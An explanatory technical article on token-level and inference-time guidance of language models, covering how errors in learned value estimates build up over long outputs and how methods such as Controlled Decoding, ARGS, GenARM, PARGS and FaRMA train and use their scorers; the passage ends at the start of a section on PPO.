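# How token-level guidance of language models holds up over long outputs and agent runs

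## What does it mean to guide a language model token by token?

Token-level guidance is a family of techniques for steering a language model while it generates text. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Guidance adds a second model, the scorer, which rates the candidate tokens before one is picked. Its ratings raise the probability of some tokens and lower that of others. The weights of the guided model, usually called the base model, do not change.

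The more common way to change a model's behaviour is further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements on pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores the quality of a complete response with a single number. They then adjust the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. Guidance starts from the same kind of reward but applies it during generation. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that this avoids the computation needed for repeated weight updates. Researchers also call guidance inference-time alignment, test-time alignment, controlled decoding or guided decoding.

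### Generation as a series of decisions

The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of decisions made in sequence. The state is the prompt plus the prefix, which is the part of the response that already exists. The action is the next token, and the transition to the next state consists of appending that token. The horizon is the number of decisions in one generation, so a 500-token answer has a horizon of 500.

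The reward usually comes only once, at the end of the response. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) sets it to zero for every token except the end-of-response marker, when the reward model scores the whole text. To rate the tenth token of a 500-token answer, a scorer therefore has to estimate a reward that comes 490 tokens later.

### The objective and the next-token rule

Maximising reward alone tends to produce degenerate text, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for quality. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

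maximise: expected reward − β × KL(guided model ‖ base model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of departing from the base model. A large β keeps the guided model close to the base model, and a small β lets reward dominate. (Notation varies. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, β multiplies the score, so a larger β there means stronger guidance.)

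This objective has an exact solution, the target distribution. For a prompt x and a complete response y,

target(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to": the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

One can sample from the target without guidance by drawing complete responses from the base model and accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(reward/β), but this can be very slow. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the running time scales with how much more likely the target makes a response than the base model does. That ratio can reach 2 to the power H for a response of H tokens, even when no single token becomes more than twice as likely. For a response of 30 tokens, it can be about a billion.

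Working token by token avoids this, provided that one knows the value function. The value of a prefix is the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways in which the base model might finish the response from there:

V(prefix) = average of exp(reward / β) over the base model's continuations

Under the target distribution, the total probability of all responses that begin with a given prefix is proportional to the base model's probability of that prefix times its value. Dividing the expression for the prefix with the new token by the expression for the prefix without it gives the probability of the new token. The value of the old prefix is the same for every candidate and drops out in the rescaling, which leaves

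target(next token | prefix) ∝ base(next token | prefix) × V(prefix + next token)

With the true value function, this rule samples exactly from the target. But the value is an average over a number of continuations that grows exponentially with length, so every practical method has to approximate it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to double a dose of painkillers, and the base model starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Maybe" 30% and "No" 10%. The reward is 1 if a doctor would approve the finished reply and 0 otherwise. Without guidance, a doctor would approve 20% of the replies that start with "Yes" (such as "Yes, but only if…"), 50% of those that start with "Maybe" and 90% of those that start with "No". The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the exact rule.

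If p is the chance of a good ending after a token, the token's value is p × exp(1/β) + (1 − p). At β = 1, this is 1.34 for "Yes", 1.86 for "Maybe" and 2.55 for "No". Multiplying these values by the base probabilities gives 0.81, 0.56 and 0.25, which rescale to 50%, 34% and 16%.

| First token | Base model | Chance of a good ending without guidance | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
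| "Yes" | 60% | 20% | 59% | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| "Maybe" | 30% | 50% | 30% | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| "No" | 10% | 90% | 11% | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| *Replies that end well* | 36% | | 38% | 60% | 97% | 100% |

"No" never rises above 25%, however strong the guidance, because guidance continues after the first token. At β = 0.25, a reply that begins with "Yes" ends well 93% of the time instead of 20%, because the same rule steers every later token. The exact rule can therefore leave a doubtful opening in place, but the good result depends on the later scores being right.

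### What the methods use as a score

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality, and multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's output. This applies Bayes' rule and corresponds to the last column of the table, where the model samples conditional on a good ending. Earlier methods of this type classified whether the text so far had the attribute. In one example, FUDGE had to complete a couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. The word "clear" was available after seven syllables, but the guided model produced "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. On 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE met the constraints of metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the base model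 and 0% for the unguided base model.

Two years later, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, tied the idea to the KL-regularised objective. Their scorer learns the expected final reward when the base model finishes the response, and the rule multiplies each base probability by exp(λ × expected reward), where λ corresponds to 1/β. This is almost the same as the exact rule, but it averages the reward before taking the exponential. In the painkiller example, the two rules nearly agree at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 Controlled Decoding would give "No" a probability of 51%, compared with 24% under the exact rule. Mudgal and colleagues had defined their objective one token at a time and noted that it was more restrictive than the whole-response version. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, later proved that the expected-reward rule does not in general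 solve the whole-response problem, and constructed simple cases where it yields too little reward or moves too far from the base model.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model instead of a special scorer. It applies the reward model to the prefix plus each of the most likely next tokens, then adds the result, times a weight w, to the base model's score for that token. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, this raised average reward by about 20% over unguided generation. The weakness is that the reward model is trained on complete responses but is used here to score partial ones. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as the token-level baseline.

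Transfer Q scores each of ten candidate tokens by having a model that has already had alignment training write out a continuation, then using the reward model to score the completed response. This is slow: in tests reported in *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), Transfer Q took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, even with each continuation cut to 20 tokens, while ARGS took 8 seconds.

GenARM took 7 seconds. Its scorer is a small language model whose token log-probabilities add up to a higher total for responses that people preferred. The scorer gives each token a score directly, in a single pass, and GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for that token by the scorer's probability raised to the power 1/β. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred GenARM's answers to those of ARGS in 65% of comparisons. Against direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training the base model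 itself, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. Xu and colleagues also proved that a scorer of this form can represent any reward over complete responses. However, GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, so it does not in general reproduce the target for the learned reward.

Later work has mostly extended these designs. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies GenARM's rule to models that answer questions about images. Chittepu and colleagues combine a reward for helpfulness with a penalty for harm and pass the combined score to existing guidance methods. They acknowledge that their safety constraint holds exactly only when selecting among complete responses and is a heuristic at the token level. In their experiments, the best inference-time method was Best-of-N, which generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

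### Tokens, blocks and steps

The mathematics also works when an action is longer than one token. Rohatgi and colleagues allow an action to be any chunk of text, and three sizes are common.

Strict token-level guidance reweights the model's options for every next token. Block-level guidance lets the base model write several short continuations, scores each, and keeps the best. Mudgal and colleagues used blocks of up to 32 tokens. At that length, a 512-token answer needs 16 guided decisions instead of 512. In pilot experiments, Liu and colleagues found that guiding blocks instead of tokens was faster and preserved effectiveness.

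Step-level guidance works on units that are meaningful in the task. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled several candidate next steps in a solution and kept those with the highest estimated chance of leading to a correct answer. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about reaching 24 by arithmetic, success rose from 11% to 79%. They distinguish this estimate from the score of a typical process reward model (PRM), which judges whether the steps taken so far are correct. A wrong step scores badly under both, but a correct step that doesn't help reach the answer can still score well under a PRM.

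An agent is a language model that works in a loop with outside tools. Each step normally consists of some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command, after which the environment returns an observation. The full record of a run is its trajectory. The theory also needs a change for agents. Zhou and colleagues derive the simple formula for the value by assuming that transitions are deterministic, which is true when each one only adds a token to the text. But a web page or a software test can return different results for the same action. Averaging exp(reward/β) over those results would give too much weight to the lucky ones, so an action could get a high score for an outcome that the agent does not control.

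### Activation steering

Activation steering intervenes earlier, before the model computes token probabilities. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer computes the token probabilities from them. Steering changes these activations during generation, usually by adding a fixed vector that researchers have associated with some trait, such as politeness or refusal. This common form adds the same vector regardless of the text so far. It doesn't rate candidate tokens, estimate how the response will end or try to reach a target distribution.

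PPLM, a 2019 method that Yang and Klein used as a baseline, is an intermediate case. It computes new adjustments to the model's activations during generation, using the gradient of a small classifier to make the desired attribute more likely. This requires access to the model's internals and is slow. PPLM took a few hours to generate 420 samples of 80 tokens, while FUDGE, which needs only the output probabilities, took 15 minutes. Results on activation steering therefore apply to token-level guidance only by analogy, because both methods act throughout a generation but may fail through different mechanisms.

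### The appeal, and the question of length

Token-level guidance is attractive in practice because one scorer can serve many purposes. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) stresses the flexibility this gives when a model's weights are frozen or inaccessible. Mudgal and colleagues applied a scorer, without retraining, to base models it had not been trained with, and it performed about as well as choosing the best of several complete responses. The scorer can also be much smaller than the model it guides. Xu and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one and recovered more than 70% of the improvement expected from training the large model. Zhou and colleagues did the same for mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter scorer.

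An operator can also change the strength of the guidance, w or λ, between one request and the next, or shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas RLHF would require a new training run. Zhou and colleagues make this work for the exact rule by learning the whole distribution of final rewards instead of a value tied to one β. Similarly, in the painkiller example, the chances of a good ending are enough to fill in every column of the table. But more strength does not always help. In ARGS, average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and the text became less coherent at high weights.

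Most of this evidence comes from short, single answers. FUDGE produced ten-syllable lines, 80-token passages and translated sentences. ARGS and the main GenARM comparison stopped at 128 tokens. Controlled Decoding produced single dialogue replies and summaries of Reddit posts. Even at these lengths, Xu and colleagues observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer.

There are also formal reasons to expect length to matter. The guided probability of a response is a product of one factor per token, so small errors in the scores can accumulate as the response gets longer. Chakraborty and colleagues' upper bound on how far Transfer Q can move from the base model also includes a term proportional to the number of tokens. Over several thousand tokens, the bound is too loose to rule out much drift, though it doesn't show that the drift occurs.

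## How do small errors in the value estimate grow with length?

The next-token rule is exact when the scorer supplies the true value function, but a learned value model always has some error, and guidance uses it at every token. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that when the errors are small everywhere but never quite zero, the guided model in unfavourable cases moves further from the target with every token. Under one condition, however, the errors cancel and length doesn't matter.

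### Measuring the error as a ratio

Their error model compares the estimated value of a prefix with its true value. An estimate has error at most ε if, for every prefix,

1 / (1 + ε) ≤ estimated value / true value ≤ 1 + ε

With ε = 0.1, no estimate is more than 10% too high or about 9% too low.

A ratio is the natural measure of error because guidance multiplies the base probabilities by the values and then rescales. If a scorer doubles the value of every candidate token, the rescaling removes the factor of two, so an error changes the final probabilities only when its factor differs between candidates.

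A value estimate can have a tiny absolute error and still give no useful guidance. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Halfway through, the true value of the correct prefix is the chance of guessing the other 20 digits, about one in a million. A scorer that outputs zero for every prefix up to that point is never wrong by more than that, but it gives no help with the first 20 digits. Researchers usually train value models by regression on sampled outcomes, and the standard guarantees for regression concern absolute error, so they don't rule out this failure.

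The ratio also depends on the strength of the guidance. The value is an average of exp(reward/β), so an error of d in reward units multiplies it by exp(d/β). On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the same scorer error of 0.025 gives an ε of about 0.025 at β = 1, but about 0.1 at β = 0.25, where the guidance is stronger.

### A small bias at every token

Rohatgi and colleagues' main example uses a base model that writes "a", "b" or "c" with probability 1/3 each at every position. A response earns a reward of 1 if it contains no "c" and 0 otherwise. The target is the base model conditional on success, so it writes "a" or "b" with probability 1/2 each at every position. The true value of a prefix without a "c" is the chance that none of the remaining letters is a "c", which is 2/3 to the power of the number of letters left.

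Now suppose that the scorer overstates the value of every prefix ending in "a" by a factor of 1 + ε and is right about all the others. The letter "c" still never appears, because its value is zero. But "a" now has a weight of 1 + ε against a weight of 1 for "b", so

probability of "a" = (1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.524 instead of 0.5. The table shows the effect of repeating this bias at every position.

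| Length in tokens | Average number of "a"s: target | Average number of "a"s: guided | Standard deviation | Total-variation distance | How much rarer guidance makes a response with equal "a"s and "b"s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 | 85,000 times |

Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If an observer sees one response and has to guess whether it came from the target or the guided model, the best possible guess is right 59% of the time at 100 tokens and 99% at 10,000 tokens.

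The distance grows with the square root of the length because the bias grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with its square root. For a response of H tokens, the expected surplus of "a"s is about εH/4 and the standard deviation of the number of "a"s is √H/2. The surplus is therefore about ε√H/2 standard deviations, and the total-variation distance is about 0.2 × ε√H until it starts to level off towards 1. Keeping the distance at 0.1 means halving the scorer's error ε each time the length quadruples, from about 0.05 at 100 tokens to 0.005 at 10,000.

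Every guided response still avoids "c" and earns the full reward, but guidance distorts the range of responses. At least half of the target's probability lies on responses with no more "a"s than "b"s, and at 10,000 tokens the guided model makes each of them at least 85,000 times rarer. This might not matter to a developer who needs one acceptable answer. But developers usually aim for the target distribution, rather than the highest reward, to keep the rest of the base model's behaviour intact, and guidance fails to do that here. Rohatgi and colleagues also construct a version with a finite β, in which "c" is allowed but earns nothing. In that version, the loss in the KL-penalised objective grows in proportion to length.

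Other errors of the same size could do more harm. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any scorer within the error bound, the total-variation distance is at most

H × √(2 log(1 + ε))

At ε = 0.1 this comes to 0.44 per token, so by the third token the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. A tighter limit follows from the fact that KL divergences add up along a response. Each token contributes at most (log(1 + ε))²/2, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that bounds total-variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, turns the sum into

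½ × log(1 + ε) × √H

Square-root growth is therefore the worst this kind of error can produce. The example is not quite the worst case, because if the scorer also understated "b" by the same factor, the distance would rise to 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.87 at 1,000.

### A score that comes one token late

A scorer can also fail by reacting too slowly. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1/H. Under the target distribution, each token is then a 1 with probability of about 73%. The scorer gives each prefix the true value of the text one token earlier.

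All the candidates for the next token follow the same earlier text, so they all get the same score, and the rescaling cancels that score. The guided model therefore behaves exactly like the base model and writes 1s half the time. Its KL-penalised objective is 0.50 when it could be 0.62, even though no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, however long the response.

The late score shows whether the last token was a good choice, but only once that token is in the text. The same paper therefore proposes an algorithm that can delete tokens as well as add them.

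Delays of this kind can arise in ordinary training because some choices are much easier to judge once their result is visible. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this with strings of binary digits in groups of five. The fifth digit of each group is 0 if the first four contain an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. A string earns a reward only if every group's fifth digit is 0, so the fourth digit is the last chance to get a group right. Value models trained on this task learned to score the fifth digit much faster than the fourth. Until a value model has learned something about the fourth digit, each group has a one in two chance of being right, so a string of eight groups succeeds once in 256 attempts and a string of ten once in 1,024. Here, unlike in the three-letter example, length reduces the reward itself.

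Hand-written rules can have a similar weakness. A common way to ban a letter is to check whether the text so far contains it. Rohatgi and colleagues used this check while a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter "e". One attempt began "Vicky is having a party and wants to buy two hamburgars". All prefixes without an "e" get the same score, so the check doesn't steer the model away from a word like "hamburgers" until the model is halfway through spelling it.

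### When the errors cancel

The way in which errors accumulate becomes clearer when one writes out the guided probability of a whole response. Let V̂ be the estimated value, and let A(prefix) be the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The rescaling divides by exactly this average, so

guided(token | prefix) = base(token | prefix) × V̂(prefix + token) / A(prefix)

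Multiplying these terms over a complete response y, and pairing each estimate with the average for the same prefix, gives

guided(y) = base(y) × V̂(y) / A(empty prefix) × product of V̂(prefix) / A(prefix) over all the prefixes in between

The last product is the part that depends on length. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, its factors are 1.048 for each prefix ending in "a" and 0.952 for each prefix ending in "b". These are all close to 1, but a long response has thousands of them.

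Now suppose that V̂(prefix) equals A(prefix) for every prefix. In other words, each estimate is the base-weighted average of the estimates one token later. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this Bellman consistency. Every factor in the product is then 1, and what remains is

guided(y) = base(y) × V̂(y) / V̂(empty prefix)

Only the estimates at the two ends matter, however many tokens lie between them. The true value function is always consistent because its value at each point is an average over all continuations, which equals the average of its values one token later.

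A small change to the three-letter example makes the scorer consistent. Suppose it overstates the value of every prefix that starts with "a" by 10%. The first letter is then "a" with probability 0.524. After that, any overstatement is the same for both allowed letters, so the rescaling removes it and each letter has a probability of exactly 1/2. The distance from the target is therefore 0.024 at both ten and 10,000 tokens. In the original example, the overstatement disappears after every "b" and comes back with the next "a", so it distorts every choice.

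For consistent estimates, Rohatgi and colleagues' limit no longer includes the factor H and becomes √(2 log(1 + ε)), or 0.44 at ε = 0.1. The tighter calculation gives 0.05. A consistent estimate can still be wrong, because it is the exact value function of a slightly different reward. Guidance then samples exactly from the target for that reward, so if the scorer has learned the wrong reward, the result is wrong at every length.

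### Implicit and explicit values

One type of scorer is consistent by construction. It takes a language model that has had further training and compares its probabilities with those of the original:

V̂(prefix + token) = V̂(prefix) × trained(token | prefix) / base(token | prefix)

In the base-weighted average, the base probabilities cancel, leaving V̂(prefix) times the sum of the trained model's probabilities. That sum is 1, so the average equals V̂(prefix) and the condition holds whatever the trained model has learned. Researchers call V̂ an implicit value function because no network outputs it directly.

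An explicit value function is a network that outputs a number for each prefix, usually trained by regression on the final rewards of sampled responses. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would match the true value function and so be consistent. In practice, this kind of training doesn't force the number for one prefix to agree with the numbers one token later.

Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains the results of an experiment in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters to steer larger GPT-2 models towards positive film reviews. When guidance acted on every token, implicit values raised the reward markedly, while explicit values had little effect. Explicit values did better when guidance ranked chunks of several tokens. This reversal makes it unlikely that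 the explicit values were simply less accurate overall.

Consistency is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it. The explicit values were used in the same expected-reward rule as in Controlled Decoding, which is inexact even with perfect predictions. The implicit values were not strictly consistent either. They came from a pair of small models but steered larger ones, so the small model's probabilities in the denominator do not cancel against the large model's probabilities in the average. Raising the ratio to a power to strengthen or weaken the guidance also prevents the cancellation.

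The exact guarantee therefore covers a case with little practical use. If the trained and guided models share a base, and the ratio is not raised to an extra power, guidance reproduces the trained model, which one could have run directly. Guiding a large model with a small pair is more useful, but consistency then holds only approximately, and how closely it holds depends on how similar the small and large base models are.

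An explicit scorer can also be trained for consistency, by fitting each estimate to the estimates one step later. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, distinguish this approach from methods such as FUDGE and Controlled Decoding, which fit every estimate directly to the final reward. They analyse the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between an estimate and the average estimate one step later. For a response of T steps, they show that a Bellman error of order 1/T is small enough for sequential Monte Carlo to sample accurately with computation that grows polynomially, instead of exponentially, with T. This method writes many responses in parallel, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping others.

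The limit is 1/T because if each of T factors is at most 1 + 1/T, their product stays below 2.72 however large T is. At 1,000 steps, that allows a mismatch of about 0.1% per step. This is stricter than square-root growth would require because it also covers responses where all the errors are in the same direction. Zhu and Lu also prove that guiding a single response without later correction cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the scorer is perfect.

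### From constructed errors to trained scorers

Rohatgi and colleagues chose the errors in their examples to make a point, so they also ran the three-letter task with value models they had trained. They sampled 500, 1,000 or 10,000 strings from the base model and trained a separate small network for each prefix length to predict whether the finished string would avoid "c". They measured the KL divergence between the guided output and the target for strings of five to ten letters, repeating each setting ten times. Both sampling methods used the true reward at the final letter, so all the finished strings were valid and only their distribution could be wrong.

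Ordinary token-level guidance ended up further from the target than the version that could delete letters, and the gap widened with length. Both methods used the same trained networks, so at least part of the error came from how guidance used the estimates. The effect of length is harder to interpret because the longer strings involved more decisions and probably also had worse value models. About 13% of random five-letter strings avoid "c", compared with 1.7% of ten-letter strings, so 500 training samples would include about 66 successes at five letters and about nine at ten. Ten letters is also too short to confirm a square-root law or predict what happens over thousands of tokens.

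Real errors might be milder than those in the example, which assumes the same bias at every position. A trained scorer may be accurate at most tokens and wrong at a few. If only one position in ten had the 10% overstatement, the distance from the target for a 10,000-token response would be 0.55 instead of 0.98, the same as for the table's 1,000-token response.

The scorer might instead overstate "a" after some prefixes and "b" after others, without any pattern. The share of "a"s would then stay close to half, and the properties that a user is likely to notice might hardly change. The total-variation distance would still grow with the square root of the length, because it depends on the probability of every individual response. However, a real scorer is not guaranteed to stay within 10%, or within any fixed ratio, as the text gets longer. The examples also assume a constant error, so they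 leave out the possibility that guidance itself leads to prefixes on which the scorer is worse.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how value errors affect sampling from real language models, using sequential Monte Carlo rather than plain token-level guidance. In a controlled task, the model had to reproduce the distribution of responses it would give to a different prompt. Value estimates further from the truth led to larger sampling errors, as the theory predicts.

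Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks did not follow this pattern. Golowich and colleagues estimated how far the scorer's implied distribution over partial solutions was from the true one, and found that a larger discrepancy often went with more correct answers. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, so a scorer that favours some of them too strongly can still lead to the right answer. A large discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that the answers have got worse.

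## How can a reward given at the end teach the value of an early token?

Many of a scorer's errors arise because guidance needs a score for every prefix, but the reward used in training exists only for complete responses. Preference datasets rarely contain judgements about unfinished text, and people would struggle to say which of two half-written answers is better.

### Scoring a prefix with a full-response reward model

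The simplest approach, used by ARGS, is to apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, even though it was trained on complete text. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual training does not ensure that these scores are meaningful.

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two complete responses, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

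loss = −log σ(reward(preferred) − reward(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one. Only complete responses appear in the formula. Two reward models that agree on all of those have the same loss, even if they disagree about every prefix, so the score of a prefix can be any number at all.

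Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a reward model gives the correct reward to every complete response and zero to every prefix. The reward model performs its task perfectly but is useless for guidance, because all candidates score zero until the last token. Until then, the guided model writes the same text as the base model.

The theorem describes what training permits, but real reward models are unlikely to be this bad. A neural network scores prefixes and complete responses with the same weights, so what it learns about one carries over to the other to some extent. ARGS raised average reward, which suggests that the prefix scores are useful. But they can still be systematically wrong. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) plotted a reward model's scores by position in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* and found that earlier tokens scored lower, which they attributed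 to the text being less complete.

Much of this bias cancels in guidance because the candidates for each position all extend the same prefix by one token. The exception is the end-of-response marker, which completes the response while every other candidate leaves it unfinished. A reward model that gives lower scores to unfinished text could therefore push the guided model to stop too early.

Some points in a text are also easier to score than others. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts responses into segments wherever the base model becomes uncertain about the next token. A model tends to be more confident in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one, so these cuts usually fall at natural breaks. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored text cut this way more accurately than text cut by the other schemes tested,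 and its accuracy was closest to its accuracy on complete responses. The scores of these partial responses also correlated more strongly with the scores of the finished ones.

Part of that correlation is automatic, because the finished response contains the opening part, and the correlation grew stronger as the opening part got longer. Responses in the main experiments were also at most 128 tokens long. A further test suggests that ending segments at a natural break matters more than how the break is found. When Li and colleagues ended each segment at a full stop, the average reward was 13.4, compared with 12.2 for the uncertainty rule, although generation needed about 55% more calls to the base model. This supports block-level guidance with an ordinary reward model, but not methods that must score a prefix in the middle of a phrase.

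### Training on shortened responses

Rashid and colleagues' own remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well as full responses. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and keep the original label, so that, for example, the first 20 tokens of the preferred response count as better than the first 20 tokens of the rejected one. They prove that, with unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that a response in the dataset starting with one prefix beats a response starting with the other.

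On summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-2 Large, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a model trained with full reinforcement learning. In dialogue with Llama 2 7B, the difference between PARGS and ARGS was only 0.09, about half the standard error of either score. PARGS also does not sample from a single target distribution. Rashid and colleagues show that each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two different optimal models, one for prefixes of the new length and one for prefixes a token shorter. Value errors cancel when the scores at neighbouring lengths are consistent with each other, but nothing enforces that consistency.

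The inherited labels cause a more basic problem, which the same group described a year later. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example with four responses and two openings:

| Response | Quality | Opening | Comparisons in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | First | Beats B |
| B | Mediocre | Second | Loses to A, beats C and D |
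| C | Poor | First | Loses to B |
| D | Poor | First | Loses to B |

The first opening inherits one win and two losses against the second. PARGS therefore learns that the first opening wins a third of the time. Guidance then favours the second, even though only the first can lead to the best response.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the base model would continue. If the base model also spoils the first opening two times out of three, the low score is a reasonable warning. But the labels reflect the endings in the dataset, which may come from other models or from people. A capable base model might nearly always continue the first opening well, and the scorer would still steer it away from that opening.

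### One ending, many endings or the next estimate

A value model avoids this problem if its training data come from the base model. Developers then have three main ways to produce a training target for each prefix.

The method that needs the least compute is to let the base model write a complete response, score it, and use that reward as the target for every prefix of the response. FUDGE and Controlled Decoding both train scorers this way. The reward from a single response may be above or below the expected reward for a prefix, but the method has no built-in bias. A network that minimises squared error learns the average target for similar prefixes, and with enough responses from the base model, that average approaches the expected reward.

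The noise in these targets doesn't grow with length. If the reward is between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.5 for a response of any length. However, the effect of a single token gets smaller. As the base model writes, the expected reward moves from its starting value to the final reward. The squared changes along the way add up, on average, to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25. Over H tokens, the typical change per token (the root mean square) is therefore at most

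1 / (2√H)

The scorer has to find differences of about this size behind noise of up to 0.5.

Monte Carlo rollouts reduce the noise by having the base model write several endings from the same prefix and using their average reward as the target. Averaging K endings divides the variance by K, again without bias. Comparing two candidates with a standard error no larger than the typical change takes up to 2H rollouts from each. The number of tokens generated also rises with the square of the response length, because a longer response has more prefixes and each prefix needs longer endings.

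| Length in tokens | Typical change in expected reward per token, at most | Rollouts per candidate to match that precision | Tokens generated for one rollout from every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 20,000 | 50 million |

These figures assume that the outcome is as uncertain as possible and that every token matters equally. In practice, a few tokens may decide most of the outcome. Their values are much easier to learn, and mistakes about the other tokens do little harm to the reward. A network also learns from similar prefixes in other responses, so it doesn't need thousands of rollouts from each prefix. But the table shows why a training method that works for 100 tokens may fail for 10,000 with the same amount of data.

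Values learned from a base model's endings also, strictly speaking, apply only to that model. Rashid and colleagues point out that a new base model needs new rollouts, although Mudgal and colleagues' scorer did transfer to other models without retraining. The 2025 paper argues that values shouldn't depend on the base model at all, because guidance is supposed to improve that model. In its example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding gives them values of 0 and 4, so it prefers the second opening, even though only the first can lead to the best response.

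The KL penalty is a good reason to reject the strong form of this argument. Pushing the base model towards an ending it would rarely write increases the penalty, so the probabilities it assigns to endings should count. The exact value function takes them into account by averaging exp(reward/β). In this example, it ranks the risky opening higher when β is below about 3 and the safe one higher when β is above that. As β becomes very large, only the average reward matters, so Controlled Decoding's target suits weak guidance. As β approaches zero, only the best possible ending matters, so the alternative that Rashid and colleagues propose suits the strongest possible guidance.

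That alternative, FaRMA, is an example of bootstrapping, in which a value model learns from its own estimates one step later. FaRMA trains each prefix towards the highest estimate among all its possible next tokens:

V(prefix) = maximum over next tokens of V(prefix + token)

Training alternates between this rule and the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses, which ties the final estimates to human preferences. The network scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so finding the maximum takes little compute. Training requires no extra rollouts, and a single lucky ending has less influence than it would if its reward were the direct target.

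Learning from later estimates introduces bias. Only the last estimate is trained directly on the reward, and every earlier one depends on a chain of estimates that may all be wrong. If each estimate adds an error in the same direction, the total error grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Taking the maximum over candidate tokens makes overestimates more likely. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.15 too high on average, and training passes this error on to the previous token's estimate.

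In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, FaRMA nevertheless did better than the other token-level methods. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. It generated the test responses in 5 minutes, while the other three took about half an hour. But FaRMA's responses averaged about 53 tokens in this test and 90 in a dialogue test, which is too short to show whether errors build up over long outputs.

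Some forms of bootstrapping, however, train estimates toward the Bellman consistency that makes value errors cancel, although FaRMA's maximum does not. Regression on final rewards keeps each estimate closer to the truth, but bootstrapping is better at making neighbouring estimates agree, and guidance over a long response needs both accuracy and agreement.

### How credit fades in PPO

The best evidence about value estimates over thousands of tokens comes from training rather than guidance. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a value model alongside the language model to predict the final reward from each prefix, as a guidance scorer does.

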